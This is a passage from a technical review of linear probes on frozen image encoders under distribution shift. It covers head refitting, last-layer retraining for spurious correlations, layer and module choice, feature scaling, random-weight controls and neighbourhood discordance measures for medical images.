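| SimSiam | 89.8 | 78.8 | 86.7 |
| VAE | 88.6 | 49.1 | 88.1 |
| β-VAE | 87.3 | 51.1 | 87.1 |
| IWAE | 87.2 | 49.0 | 88.1 |
| Autoencoder | 83.8 | 71.7 | 84.4 |

Refitting the head on target data removed most of the drop for every encoder. The gain was largest for three of the autoencoders, which rose from chance to about 88%. SimCLR and BYOL stayed first and second in the ranking. The supervised encoder fell from third to sixth, and VAE rose from seventh to joint third, although most of the target-fitted scores are within a standard deviation or two of each other.

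The choice of head may also affect rank transfer. The encoders' ranking by source accuracy has a Spearman correlation with their target ranking of 0.83 under source-fitted heads and 0.60 under target-fitted heads. One might expect the opposite from the studies of ImageNet and blood cells, where rankings carried over better when the researchers fitted new heads. With only eight encoders, the difference between 0.83 and 0.60 could easily be chance.

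On FMoW, a collection of satellite images showing 62 types of land use and buildings, refitting the head recovered much less of the lost accuracy. Shi and colleagues scored each encoder by its accuracy in the worst region. The supervised encoder scored 73.3% on source data. On target data it scored 28.7% with the source-fitted head and 35.6% with the target-fitted head, so refitting recovered only 6.9 of the 44.6 points lost. The order of the eight encoders stayed the same, apart from one tie. Shi and colleagues conclude from the gaps that unsupervised encoders are less sensitive to shift. This is true by that measure, since the supervised encoder had by far the largest gap after refitting, but it also had the highest target accuracy with either head and would still be the best choice for these images.

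Others at the time also saw the head as the main problem. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2022), in *Domain-Adjusted Regression*, argued that ordinary training may already learn good enough features, and that the bottleneck is finding a robust predictor that uses them. *FiSeR* (2026), a later paper on detecting AI-generated images, likewise attributes detectors' poor results on unfamiliar datasets mainly to a mismatch between head and target data. Refitting the head with 20 shots of target data raised its own detector's AUROC to 99 out of 100, and the gain was similar for kNN, linear, support-vector and prototype heads. However, the refitted heads used whichever intermediate layer had the highest AUROC for each detector, so some of the gain may come from the choice of layer.

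The location of misclassified inputs in feature space doesn't alone show whether the weakness is in the representation or the head. *Neural Collapse in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) reports that under shift, the features of misclassified images are far from the head's weight vector for the true class and close to the one for a wrong class. For a linear head, this is nearly the definition of misclassification. It could happen because the features moved as a group but stayed separable, or because the classes merged.

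### Last-layer retraining under spurious correlations

A spurious correlation is a pattern that predicts the labels in the training data but is irrelevant to the task. In the Waterbirds benchmark, photographs of land birds and water birds are pasted onto backgrounds of land or water. Bird and background match in 4,555 training images and conflict in only 240, so a network can do well in training by relying mostly on the background. Its accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background shows how much it uses this shortcut.

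In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained networks on such data in the ordinary way, froze everything except the last layer, and fitted a new last layer on a small set with equal numbers of examples from each group. They call this deep feature reweighting. The table gives worst-group accuracy, then mean accuracy, in percent.

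| Dataset and task | Shortcut | Original head | Refitted head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, type of bird | Background | 74.9 / 98.1 | 92.9 / 94.2 |
| CelebA, blond hair or not | Gender | 46.9 / 95.3 | 88.3 / 91.3 |
| MultiNLI, relation of two sentences | Negation words | 65.9 / 82.8 | 74.7 / 82.1 |
| CivilComments, toxic or not | Mention of a demographic group | 55.6 / 92.1 | 70.1 / 87.2 |

Mean accuracy falls because it weights each group by its share of the training data, where the shortcut usually works. Group DRO, which uses group labels to train the whole network, had worst-group accuracies of 91.4%, 88.9%, 77.7% and 69.9%. Refitting one layer did about as well on three datasets and three percentage points worse on MultiNLI.

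A separate test supports the claim that the representation already contained the features. Kirichenko and colleagues replaced the backgrounds of the test images with plain grey. Without any refitting, a network that had never seen a mismatched bird and background had a worst-group accuracy of 38.4% on the original images and 94% on the grey ones. The network had started from ImageNet weights, so its bird features may have come from pretraining. On data like MNIST-CIFAR, without pretraining and with a perfect correlation between digit and photograph, Kirichenko and colleagues could not recover the photograph's class nearly as well, which agrees with Shi and colleagues' result for the supervised encoder.

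These benchmarks make it more likely that the weakness is in the head, because only the proportions of the groups differ between source and target. A picture of a water bird on land gets the same features however rare such pictures are. The head is a less likely explanation under a shift such as a new scanner, which changes the features themselves.

Kirichenko and colleagues' ImageNet results show the limits of refitting the head when the images change. They fitted a new head on ImageNet together with a stylised copy that lacked the original textures. This raised accuracy on ImageNet-R, a set of artistic renderings, from 23.8% to 27.2%, close to the 27.6% reached by training the whole network on the same images. On ImageNet-C, a set of corrupted photographs, the new head raised accuracy only from 39.8% to 40.7%, while training the whole network raised it to 45.7%. Because the training images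 were the same, most of the possible gain on corrupted photographs required different features.

Later work has used the method to measure the quality of representations and has explained much of its success. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) compares encoders by refitting their last layers on data without the shortcut. Features from ordinary training were nearly as good as those from methods designed for group robustness, while architecture and pretraining made a large difference. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) tests the method on medical data and finds that it can raise worst-group accuracy but leaves the model susceptible to spurious correlations.

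Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, asked why refitting the head had sometimes seemed to help even when the new data had the same imbalance as the old. They varied the ratio of minority to majority examples from 0.05 to 1, separately for the network's training data and for the held-out data used to refit the head. To keep the comparison fair, they also trained the networks without refitting on the held-out data. Refitting clearly helped only when the new data were better balanced than the old, and it hurt when they were less balanced. On MultiNLI, where the classes are already balanced, ordinary training had higher worst-group accuracy than any version of refitting.

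Hill and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes mainly from the new data's better group balance, since new data with the same imbalance did not help. This suggests that any comparison of source-fitted and target-fitted heads would benefit from a third head, refitted on fresh source data with the same class mix as the target data. Only the target-fitted head's gain over this third head would count as evidence about the shift.

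A head can also improve without any new labels. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, start from the penalty that logistic regression puts on large weights. If v_j is the weight on direction j after every direction has been rescaled to unit variance, and λ_j is the direction's original variance, the penalty is proportional to

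Σ_j v_j² / λ_j.

Using a low-variance direction incurs a larger penalty, so the head relies more on high-variance directions even when others predict the labels equally well. Whitening removes this tendency by making the variances equal and removing the correlations between features. It raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 13.5 points, using only the ordinary source labels. Since the encoder stayed the same, that part of the error came from the head. On MultiNLI the change was not statistically significant, possibly because negation words are not a high-variance feature there.

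### Encoders that fail on target data

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Contamination*, tested whether an encoder can learn robust features by copying them. They used six pretrained encoders, including versions of CLIP, as teachers. For each one, they trained a randomly initialised student with the same architecture to reproduce the teacher's feature vectors on source images. They then used source labels to fit linear heads to the teachers and students, and tested them on eight shifted datasets.

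The students did about as well as their teachers on source data but much worse on target data. On the ImageNet shifts, they closed only about half the gap in effective robustness between standard models and the teachers, and even less on iWildCam and DomainNet. Teacher and student had similar features and the same labels on source data, so their heads should have been similar too. The difference on target data must therefore come mostly from how the encoders represent unfamiliar images.

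This experiment traces the difference to the encoder, but it doesn't show whether a new head could repair it, because all the heads were fitted to source data. A student might move the features of every sketch in the same direction and leave the classes separable, in which case a head fitted to target data would recover much of the loss.

Zhang and colleagues' theory describes how an encoder could permanently lose information. They study a two-layer network with ReLU units, which output zero whenever their input is negative. The input has core features, which have the same sign as the label, and background features, which are unrelated to the label but are positive in all source data and negative in all target data. During training, a unit that responds mainly to one class learns mainly from examples of that class. The background features in those examples are positive on average, so the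 unit acquires a positive weight on them. In a linear network, the contributions from the two classes would cancel.

In a made-up example with two units, unit P computes core + background and unit N computes −core + background. The core feature is 0.6 for the positive class and −0.6 for the negative class.

| Data | Class | Background | Output of P | Output of N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Positive | 0.5 | 1.1 | 0 |
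| Source | Negative | 0.5 | 0 | 1.1 |
| Target | Positive | −0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Target | Negative | −0.7 | 0 | 0 |

The source features separate the classes perfectly. On target data, the background pushes both units below zero for both classes, so every input has the same feature vector and no head could tell the classes apart. Real encoders have many more units and would rarely lose all information about the class, but the example shows that a shift can destroy this information even when the shifted feature is uncorrelated with the label.

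Heim (2023), in *Towards Better Understanding of Domain Shift on Linear-Probed Visual Foundation Models*, gives more direct evidence against some encoders. He fitted linear probes on shifted data and found that, with some models, accuracy was low even on the data used for fitting. He concludes that linear probes cannot transfer accurately with those models.

Low training accuracy is stronger evidence of a weak representation than low test accuracy, because a shortage of target labels can't explain it. A smaller training set is easier to fit. Low training accuracy could still come from a strong penalty on the weights, too little optimisation or incorrect labels. The result also applies only to linear heads on the layer tested. The classes might be separable with a nonlinear head or at an earlier layer. *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization* (2025) found that heads refitted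 on earlier layers often generalise better than heads refitted on the last layer.

### Limits of the refitting test

The target-fitted head usually learns from far fewer examples than the source-fitted head, so part of the remaining gap may come from sample size. In the illustration at the start, if a source head fitted on as many labels as the target head scored 92% on source data instead of 98%, then 6 of the 8 remaining points might reflect the shortage of labels, leaving only 2 for the shift. With few labels, refitting can also lower accuracy. In a version of Camelyon17 where Shi and colleagues made the hospital predict the label perfectly in the source data, refitting lowered BYOL's target accuracy by 2.2 points, though with a standard deviation of 4. Plotting target accuracy against the number of target labels helps, because a curve that is still rising means the features could support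 a better head.

The remaining gap may also reflect a harder task. If the new scanner's images are blurred, or if the people who labelled them disagreed, as laboratory staff did about band neutrophils, 90% may be close to the best achievable. Comparing encoders can help rule this out. If another frozen encoder reaches 97% with a head fitted to the target labels, or if the first encoder reaches 97% after fine-tuning on those labels, the task was not the limit.

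A high target-fitted score can also be misleading, because the new head may learn a shortcut in the target data. Suppose the new hospital photographed most of its lymphocytes on a day when the stain was unusually dark. A head fitted on those images can use the darkness and still do well on held-out images from the same days. Shi and colleagues saw something similar with coloured shapes. For an autoencoder, the refitted head's accuracy at recognising shapes depended on how strongly colour and shape were correlated in the target data, but not on their correlation in the encoder's training data. The head was probably using colour where it could. Testing on other patients and days gives some protection against such shortcuts, but testing on a random split of the same images does not.

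Refitting also adapts the head to the target's class mix. If 62% of target cells are neutrophils, compared with 20% in a balanced source set, a new head gains accuracy just by predicting neutrophil more often. One can measure this effect by refitting only the constants b_c and keeping the source-fitted weights. If that recovers most of the lost accuracy, the source-fitted weights still work on the target.

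A large gain from refitting shows that a new head can repair much of the damage, but the encoder may still have caused it. VAE's 39-point gain on Camelyon17 means that its features still separated tumour from normal tissue at the new hospital, but had changed so much that the old head was at chance. With a more stable encoder, the old head would have kept working. "Head bias" is therefore a slightly misleading name for this gain when the features have changed.

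### Which head to use for which question

| Labels used to fit the head | What its target accuracy measures |
|---|---|
| Source labels | How well the existing classifier works on the new data without new labels |
| Some target labels | How well a linear classifier on these features can work once someone has labelled target data |
| Labels balanced across groups | How well the features support a linear classifier that cannot rely on the known shortcut |

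Users of a deployed system often have only source labels. In Shi and colleagues' Camelyon17 results, the supervised encoder scored 79.4% with source labels alone and VAE scored 49.1%, so a hospital with no labels of its own should choose the supervised encoder. If the hospital could label a tenth of its images, VAE would be slightly ahead, at 88.1% to 86.8%, but that difference is smaller than the standard deviation of either score. In that case, having the labels would matter much more than which of the two encoders the hospital chose.

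## How much do the layer, feature scaling and probe settings matter?

A frozen encoder computes feature vectors at every layer, but most of the probes described so far use only those from the final layer. The user also has to choose how to scale the features, how to combine the vectors from different parts of an image, and which k or penalty to use. Any of these choices can change scores on shifted data, sometimes by more than the difference in scores between two encoders.

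### Probes on earlier layers

In *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization*, Uselis and Oh fitted linear probes on the layers of frozen networks and tested them on nine shifted datasets. The networks were mostly trained for the task on source images from the same dataset, so they were not general-purpose encoders. The table gives the best earlier layer's gain over the last layer, in percentage points, with probes fitted on target data.

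| Dataset | What changes | ResNet | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMNIST | The colour of a digit stops predicting its label | +16.8 | +1.1 |
| CIFAR-10C | Blur, noise and other corruptions | +6.3 | +1.3 |
| CIFAR-100C | The same corruptions, with 100 classes | +1.6 | −0.2 |
| MultiCelebA (worst group) | The mix of groups in photographs of faces | +6.3 | – |

These figures use the layer with the highest test accuracy, which makes the gains look larger than they are. Suppose seven layers have the same true accuracy, near 80%, and the test set has 400 images. Each measured accuracy then has a standard error of 2 points, and the best of seven independent scores would be about 2.7 points too high on average. The inflation is smaller in practice because the layers are tested on the same images, so their errors are correlated. It could still account for the vision transformers' gains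 of about one point, but it is very unlikely to explain the gain of 16.8 points.

Uselis and Oh also tested source-fitted heads, in a setting they call zero-shot. Using the best earlier layer instead of the last raised worst-group accuracy from 79.4% to 87.1% on Waterbirds, from 56.0% to 82.0% on CelebA and from 20.8% to 46.0% on MultiCelebA. Gains on four variants of ImageNet were only 0.3 to 2 points. They fitted the heads' weights on source labels alone, but used labelled target data to choose the layer, the learning rate and the penalty. For the ImageNet variants, they made these choices on the test images. A hospital with no target labels could not choose this way, and source accuracy would be a poor guide to the layer because it was nearly always highest at or near the last one.

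The layer just before the last would have been a good fixed choice on Waterbirds, where it reached 86.7%. But the best layer varied across datasets, and the best layer for a given corruption of CIFAR-10 was often not the best for the same corruption of CIFAR-100.

Waterbirds also shows that the last layer can perform poorly because of the head fitted to it. With target-fitted heads, the last layer and the one before it had almost the same worst-group accuracy, 93.9% and 94.0%. With source-fitted heads, they differed by 7.3 points. The last layer still separated the birds, but fitting its head on source labels gave a worse boundary.

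Earlier layers of a ResNet also have more features, which could give their probes an advantage. In the ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, the sixth of eight layers has 4,096 features and the last has 512. Uselis and Oh reduced every layer to 512 features with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of highest variance. The sixth layer's lead on CIFAR-10C fell only from 5.4 points to 4.7, but the fifth layer's fell from 4.4 to 1.5.

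### Layers and modules of vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and passes them through a stack of blocks. In each block, an attention step exchanges information between patches, and then a feedforward network processes each patch separately. The feedforward network expands a patch's vector to four times its length, applies a nonlinear function called the activation, and compresses the result back to the original length. Probes normally use the output of the whole block.

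In *Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Feofanov and colleagues (2026) probed eight places inside every block of one vision transformer with 86 million parameters. The table gives accuracy in percent at three of these places, using the best layer for each.

| Dataset | After the activation | Normalised input to the feedforward network | Block output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers102 | 91.64 | 96.62 | 96.62 |
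| Pets | 83.46 | 89.51 | 89.18 |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.30 | 92.20 | 92.07 |
| CIFAR-10C, contrast | 80.20 | 79.05 | 77.95 |
| CIFAR-10C, speckle noise | 63.35 | 59.95 | 59.80 |
| Sketches | 34.90 | 33.07 | 32.99 |

The activation was 1.0 to 3.7 points better than the block output on corrupted images and drawings, but 5.0 to 6.8 points worse on the three easiest datasets. Odonnat and colleagues conclude that the activation is best under a large shift and the normalised input under a small one. The evidence for the first conclusion is much stronger, because the normalised input beat the block output by at most 0.33 points on the easy datasets. The extra length of the activation vectors cannot fully explain their advantage, because the vectors just before the activation are equally long and did worse on all the corrupted images and drawings.

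Here, "shift" means the difference between the encoder's pretraining images and the new dataset, which is not what it meant in most of the earlier comparisons. All the heads were fitted on target data, so the results do not show whether a head fitted on source data would keep working.

A larger follow-up, *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues, 2026), covers 15 vision encoders and 18 datasets. The best place to probe is again the one with the highest test accuracy, this time among hundreds of candidates. It was the activation in 64.8% of the 270 encoder-dataset combinations and the block output in 5.9%. Always probing the final layer's activation, which needs no search, beat probing the final block output in 63.7% of combinations and achieved about 42% of the gain available from the best place.

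The follow-up also tests source-fitted heads, trained on CIFAR-10 and applied to CIFAR-10C. As corruption became more severe, the gain from probing at the best place grew and the best layer moved earlier. Gains were also larger on harder datasets, with a correlation of 0.87. Some of that correlation is unavoidable, because an encoder that already scores 99.6% on Flowers102 can gain at most 0.4 points.

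The two studies' results for the final layer conflict. Its activation did badly under a large shift in the first study but was the best fixed choice in the second. The first study used the CLS token, an extra vector that many vision transformers add to the patch vectors to summarise the image, while the second averaged the patch vectors and standardised the features. The second study also used different encoders, so the cause of the conflict is unclear, but advice about which layer to probe may hold only for one way of pooling.

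Taking features from a different place in the network can also reverse the ranking of encoders. These accuracies are for three encoders with 307 million parameters each, tested on the camera-trap pictures of iWildCam. They were calculated from the differences published by Odonnat and colleagues.

| Encoder | Final block output | Final activation | Best place by test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIMv2 | 71.6 | 71.3 | 73.5 |
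| DINOv2 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 73.1 |
| DINOv3 | 67.1 | 72.9 | 72.9 |

DINOv3 ranks last of the three encoders with the usual features and first with the activation. When each encoder is probed at its best place, the order is the same as with the usual features, but the three are within 0.6 points of each other. Averaged over all 18 datasets, the block output and the activation give the same order.

*Vertical Fusion* (2026) reports that for 18% to 76% of the images that a last-layer probe on DINOv2 misclassified, depending on the dataset, at least one of 11 probes on earlier layers was right. This measure is generous because it counts an image if any of the 11 probes is right, even by chance. If each had an independent 10% chance of being right on such an image, at least one would be right 69% of the time. A user would also need to know which layer to trust for each image.

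### Feature scaling

Suppose a query has features (0, 0), a stored example of the same class is at (5, 0), and an example of another class is at (0, 2). The distances are 5 and 2, so 1-NN picks the wrong class. If the features have standard deviations of 10 and 1, dividing by them moves the examples to (0.5, 0) and (0, 2). The same-class example is now nearer, so 1-NN picks the right class.

Nearest-neighbour and centroid probes depend directly on scale because they add up squared differences, so a feature with large values can outweigh all the others. A linear head can compensate by giving such a feature a small weight, and with enough training and no penalty, its decisions are the same at any scale. A penalty on squared weights makes scale matter indirectly, because features that vary less need larger weights to have the same effect. For example, if two features have standard deviations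 of 10 and 1, they need weights of 0.1 and 1 to change the score by 1 per standard deviation, so the penalty is 100 times as large for the second feature. After standardisation, both weights are 1 and the penalties are equal.

The optimiser can also make a linear head sensitive to feature scale. If all features are ten times smaller, the weights must be ten times larger, while each gradient step is ten times smaller, so plain gradient descent needs about 100 times as many steps. *Self-Supervised Learning with a Multi-Task Latent Space Objective* (2026) standardises features so that one learning rate works for every encoder. Marks and colleagues found large gains from normalisation especially often among encoders trained to fill in masked patches.

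Standardisation doesn't always help on target data. In the earlier example with nucleus shape and stain colour, colour stops separating the classes on the new scanner. Standardising with source statistics changes the centroid probe's accuracy there as follows.

| Variance of shape, colour | Scaling | Source accuracy | Target accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0.25 | None | 96.3% | 81.4% |
| 1, 0.25 | Standardised | 97.9% | 78.3% |
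| 0.25, 4 | None | 83.4% | 68.6% |
| 0.25, 4 | Standardised | 96.2% | 92.1% |

Standardisation reduces the weight of features that vary a lot, which makes the centroid probe more like the fitted head. The standardised probe therefore shares some of the fitted head's loss when colour varies little within each class and some of its gain when colour varies a lot. Source accuracy rises in both cases, so the user can't tell from it whether standardisation will help on the new scanner.

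### Scaling with target statistics

The standard deviations in this table come from source data. Subtracting the target mean and dividing by the target standard deviation instead would adapt the probe to the target, even without labels. The result would no longer describe a classifier that a hospital could apply to the first image from a new scanner.

*Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) gives a reason to expect such a correction to work. It plots features of tissue images from several scanners in two dimensions, and each scanner's points form a similar shape in a different position. Subtracting each scanner's mean would remove a shift like this. However, the plot shows only the two dimensions with the most variance, and a classifier may depend on others. The mean also changes with the mix of classes, which is why re-standardisation sometimes lowered scores in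 the blood-cell study.

Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, show how much a transfer result can depend on these corrections. They drew cartoon scenes of four people and two animals in two visual styles, fitted linear regressors to predict the figures' positions in one style, and tested them on the other. They centred the features of each style on that style's own mean, which uses unlabelled target data. With CLS features from the base-size DINOv3, predicted and true positions had a correlation of 0.38 in one direction of transfer and 0.53 in the other. R² was still as low as −58.8, because the features also differ in scale between the styles. When they rescaled the predictions using labels for half of the target scenes, R² rose to 0.16 and 0.31.

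### k, distance and penalty strength

In *Domain-Specific Self-Supervised Learning for Cuneiform Sign Representation* (2026), raising k from 1 to 20 increased the kNN accuracy of an encoder trained on cuneiform signs from 13.7% to 17.0%, and that of an ImageNet encoder from 6.1% to 8.4%. The cuneiform encoder was ahead at every k, by 7.7 to 8.9 points. Because accuracies moved by 2 to 3 points, the choice of k could still change the ranking of encoders whose scores are closer together. The comparison doesn't test whether a value of k that suits source data will suit shifted data.

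Cosine similarity compares only the directions of vectors, so a stored vector at (10, 10) is a perfect match for a query at (1, 1), although (1, 0) is much nearer in Euclidean distance. If every vector has length 1, both measures give the same neighbours. Dividing vectors by their lengths does not equalise the scales of individual features, so a high-variance feature can still dominate cosine similarity. *Masked Swingers* (2026) therefore standardises each feature before dividing by length.

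The strength of the penalty can decide a comparison between encoders because the effect of a fixed penalty depends on the scale of the features. Kutluozen and colleagues compared DINOv3 with an untrained copy of the same network, whose features had 14 to 29 times less total variance. With a fixed penalty, R² within one style was 0.88 for the trained encoder and 0.33 for the untrained one. When they chose the penalty for each encoder by cross-validation, R² rose to 0.91 and 0.66, so the fixed penalty accounted for more than half of the original gap.

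### Token pooling and image size

A vision transformer produces many vectors per image, and a probe can use the CLS token, the average of the patch vectors, or several of these together. In Kutluozen and colleagues' cartoon scenes with a fixed penalty, using the patch average instead of the CLS token raised R² from 0.87 to 0.91 for the positions of the small animals, but lowered it from 0.89 to 0.77 for the people. Over all positions, the CLS token did better, with an R² of 0.88 compared with 0.82. With a cross-validated penalty, the patch average did better, at 0.93 compared with 0.91. The patch average also transferred better to the other style, with a mean correlation of 0.57 compared with 0.46.

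Probing papers also differ in how they prepare images. *Self-Supervised Learning with a Multi-Task Latent Space Objective* shrinks the shorter side to 256 pixels and cuts out the central 224 by 224, whereas *Masked Swingers* shrinks the shorter side to 224 before cropping. With a square photograph, the first method discards 23% of the image and makes objects about 14% larger than the second does. This could matter for cells, whose size helps to identify them. In the blood-cell study, changing only the image size changed the ranking of the encoders.

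### Choosing settings without target labels

A result shows how well a source-fitted probe transfers only if researchers chose the layer, k, distance, penalty, pooling and image size without target labels. They can use target labels for these choices, but they have to say so, because the result then measures something different. One source-only procedure is to set aside part of the source data, choose every setting on that part, and test on the target once. If the source data come from several hospitals, holding out one hospital at a time is probably better, because the chosen settings then have to work at a hospital the probe has not seen.

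Papers differ in how they choose probe settings, even without a shift. *Self-Supervised Learning with a Multi-Task Latent Space Objective* reports the better of the results for k = 10 and k = 20. *Masked Swingers* tries at least 144 combinations of k and temperature and chooses the best on the evaluation images themselves. It follows the same procedure for every model, so the comparison between models may be roughly fair even if all the scores are slightly too high. *When Softmax Fails at the Top* chooses settings on a validation set taken from the training data and reports test accuracy only for the chosen ones.

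Under a shift, treating encoders equally isn't enough, because choosing settings on target data also finds real improvements that a user without target labels would miss. This would help an encoder with one excellent middle layer more than one whose layers are all similar.

Source data may also contain too little information to choose a setting, as with the penalty strength in the blood-cell study. Reporting the target ranking for several values is then more informative than picking one.

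### Probing an encoder with random weights

Part of a probe's score comes from the network's architecture and number of features rather than from pretraining. To measure this part, one can fit the same kind of probe to features from a randomly weighted network with the same architecture, then test it on the same data. Random networks can do surprisingly well because they compute many different nonlinear functions of the input, which a linear probe can combine to approximate other functions. For sufficiently smooth targets, Kutluozen and colleagues use earlier theory to derive a bound in which halving the permitted squared error doubles the number of random features required. In their simulation with two hidden quantities, about 100 random features were enough for an R² close to 1.

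Results vary more on real images. For the cartoon scenes, the table shows R² for predicting positions within one style, with penalties chosen by cross-validation, and the average correlation after transfer to the other style.

| Encoder | Features | R², pretrained | R², random | Transfer, pretrained | Transfer, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3, small | 384 | 0.86 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.09 |
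| DINOv3, base | 768 | 0.91 | 0.66 | 0.46 | 0.10 |
| DINOv3, large | 1,024 | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.06 |
| CLIP, base | 768 | 0.87 | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| ResNet-50 | 2,048 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.27 | 0.46 |

A randomly initialised ResNet-50 scored slightly higher than the pretrained one, so the pretrained network's R² of 0.93 is no evidence that it learned anything about position. Even a linear regressor on the raw pixels of images shrunk to 32 by 32 reached 0.995. These scenes are unusually simple. Pretraining made a larger difference on photographs of faces, where the R² for 40 attributes such as hair colour was 0.39 with DINOv3-base and 0.07 with its randomly initialised version.

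The random scores also rise with the size of DINOv3, from 0.45 to 0.74, so the large model may outperform the small one partly because it has more features. A similar control would also be useful for the activations in vision transformers, since they have four times as many features as the block output.

Probe settings need to be chosen as carefully for the random control as for the encoder under test. If Kutluozen and colleagues had kept the fixed penalty, randomly initialized DINOv3-base would have scored half as well as it did with a suitable penalty. Most of the random-encoder scores in the table come from one random initialization each, so small differences between them mean little.

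Under a shift, the control also has to be tested on the target data. Within one style, pretrained CLIP is far better than its random version at locating the figures. After transfer to the other style, the correlations are 0.34 for pretrained CLIP and 0.31 for the random version, so very little of the advantage from pretraining carried over.

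## What do neighbourhood measures show that a trained head does not?

A fitted head can classify well even if the class affects only a small part of the feature vector. Suppose an encoder has 501 independent features, each with variance 1. 500 are pure noise, and one is 3 higher on average in images with a disease. A head that uses only this feature has an AUROC of 0.98, meaning that it scores a random positive (an image with the disease) above a random negative 98% of the time. But the noise dominates the distances between images, so a positive is closer to another random positive than to a random negative only about 55% of the time. The nearest of many images would reflect the class somewhat more clearly, but still less clearly than the head does.

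Neighbourhood measures directly describe the distances between representations that a kNN probe uses. Most of them need labels, but none require training. They are meant to show what makes an encoder represent two images as similar, which a head's accuracy can hide.

### Rare classes have distant neighbours

A raw count of neighbours can be badly misleading when one class is rare. In a dataset of 900 negative and 100 positive images whose features are unrelated to the disease, 900 of the 999 other images are negative for any given positive, so its nearest neighbour is negative about 90% of the time. The positions are random, but the count makes it look as if the encoder places diseased tissue among healthy tissue.

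Using more neighbours makes this worse. In the same data, the fifth-nearest negative is closer than the fifth-nearest positive about 99.9% of the time, because the larger class has more chances to supply a close match. At a hospital with 500 images of each class, both figures would be about 50%. The same encoder can therefore produce very different neighbour counts at two hospitals simply because the disease is more common at one of them.

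### Equal-sized candidate sets

Tayebi Arasteh, Nebelung and Truhn (2026), in *CANDOR*, remove this effect by searching equally many positives and negatives. The name is short for chance-calibrated neighbourhood discordance, and the method works as follows:

1. Group images acquired in the same way. For chest radiographs, a group is one site and one view.
2. From each group, draw a set of positives and a set of negatives of the same size, with at most 4,000 images in each.
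3. For each positive, calculate its average cosine similarity to its five nearest positives, c⁺, and to its five nearest negatives, c⁻.
4. Call the positive discordant if c⁻ is greater than c⁺. The discordance rate D is the share of positives that are discordant.

The chance level follows from a symmetry. If the features contain no information about the label, swapping the labels of the two sets changes nothing about their distribution. The swap also turns c⁻ − c⁺ into its negative, so positive and negative differences must be equally likely. Without ties, D is therefore ½, however rare the disease is. (A positive cannot be its own neighbour, so its own set may be one image smaller. This raises the chance level to at most 0.501 with 4,000 images.)

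Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues checked this by shuffling the labels of chest radiographs. The median rate was 0.498 with equal sets and 0.996 when they searched all positives and negatives.

The study applied the method to 22 encoders and 605,443 images from 20 public datasets, covering eight tasks in seven domains. About 91% of the images are chest radiographs. The table gives results for six of the 11 encoders tested on these radiographs, averaged over 12 findings such as pneumonia. RAD-DINO, DenseNet-121 and BiomedCLIP are the specialist encoders, and the last row is a network with random weights.

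| Encoder | AUROC of linear head | D, equal sets | Rate, all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAD-DINO | 0.718 | 0.277 | 0.732 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.722 | 0.338 | 0.823 |
| BiomedCLIP | 0.695 | 0.375 | 0.849 |
| DINOv3-S | 0.664 | 0.405 | 0.882 |
| DINOv3-L | 0.656 | 0.428 | 0.893 |
| Random ViT-L | 0.597 | 0.463 | 0.927 |

Every encoder appears to be worse than chance when all images are candidates, but is better than chance with equal sets. Using equal sets also nearly removes the effect of rarity. Across combinations of encoder and finding, the correlation between the rate and the number of positives changes from −0.883 with all images to −0.084 with equal sets.

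The correction matters less for ranking encoders on the same data, since they all face the same imbalance. The rankings with and without the correction have a correlation of 0.891. It matters more when comparing different findings, or hospitals where the same finding is not equally common.

D and the linear head rank the 11 encoders similarly, with a correlation of 0.855 after reversing the sign because a lower D is better. Much of this agreement comes from both ranking the specialists above the general-purpose encoders and the random network last. Among the seven general-purpose encoders, the correlation calculated from the published scores is only about 0.46. On single findings, the correlation averages 0.513.

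Results on other tasks show why a random network is a useful comparison here too. For tumour tissue, D was between 0.027 and 0.063 for the seven pathology encoders and 0.117 for the random network. For glaucoma, the median was 0.500, yet linear heads on the trained encoders had AUROCs of 0.639 to 0.717. Their features contain information about glaucoma, but this information has little effect on which images are neighbours.

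Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues stress that the best encoder on every task has a D below ½. This is weak evidence for mammograms, because the lowest of the eight D values was 0.464, from 500 positives, and the lowest of eight independent results at chance would be about 0.468 on average. One encoder had a D of 0.580 on mammograms. D can exceed ½ if positives vary more than negatives do, because each positive is then far from the others.

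### Discordant images and missed findings

A head is more likely to misclassify a discordant image, but it usually still classifies it correctly. On the chest test images, linear heads missed 30.1% of discordant positives and 16.5% of other positives. This gap was 30 percentage points for DenseNet-121 but less than 4 for the random network.

A geometric bound gives part of the reason. If all vectors have length 1 and a head's score changes by at most L per unit of distance, the head can separate a positive from all the negatives with a margin of at most ½L√(2 − 2c⁻). With c⁻ = 0.95, this is 0.16L. A small margin can still give a correct answer, so the bound does not imply the head will fail.

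D cannot be used to find the images that a head will miss, as Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues say themselves. Calculating whether an image is discordant requires its label, and a user who has the label has no need for the prediction. They tried two substitutes that do not need it:

- The mixture of labels among an image's nearest training images detected head errors with an AUROC of 0.522, hardly better than chance. The head's own confidence reached 0.868 on the same images.
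- Replacing the true label with the head's prediction in the calculation of c⁻ − c⁺ gave 0.652, compared with 0.791 for confidence.

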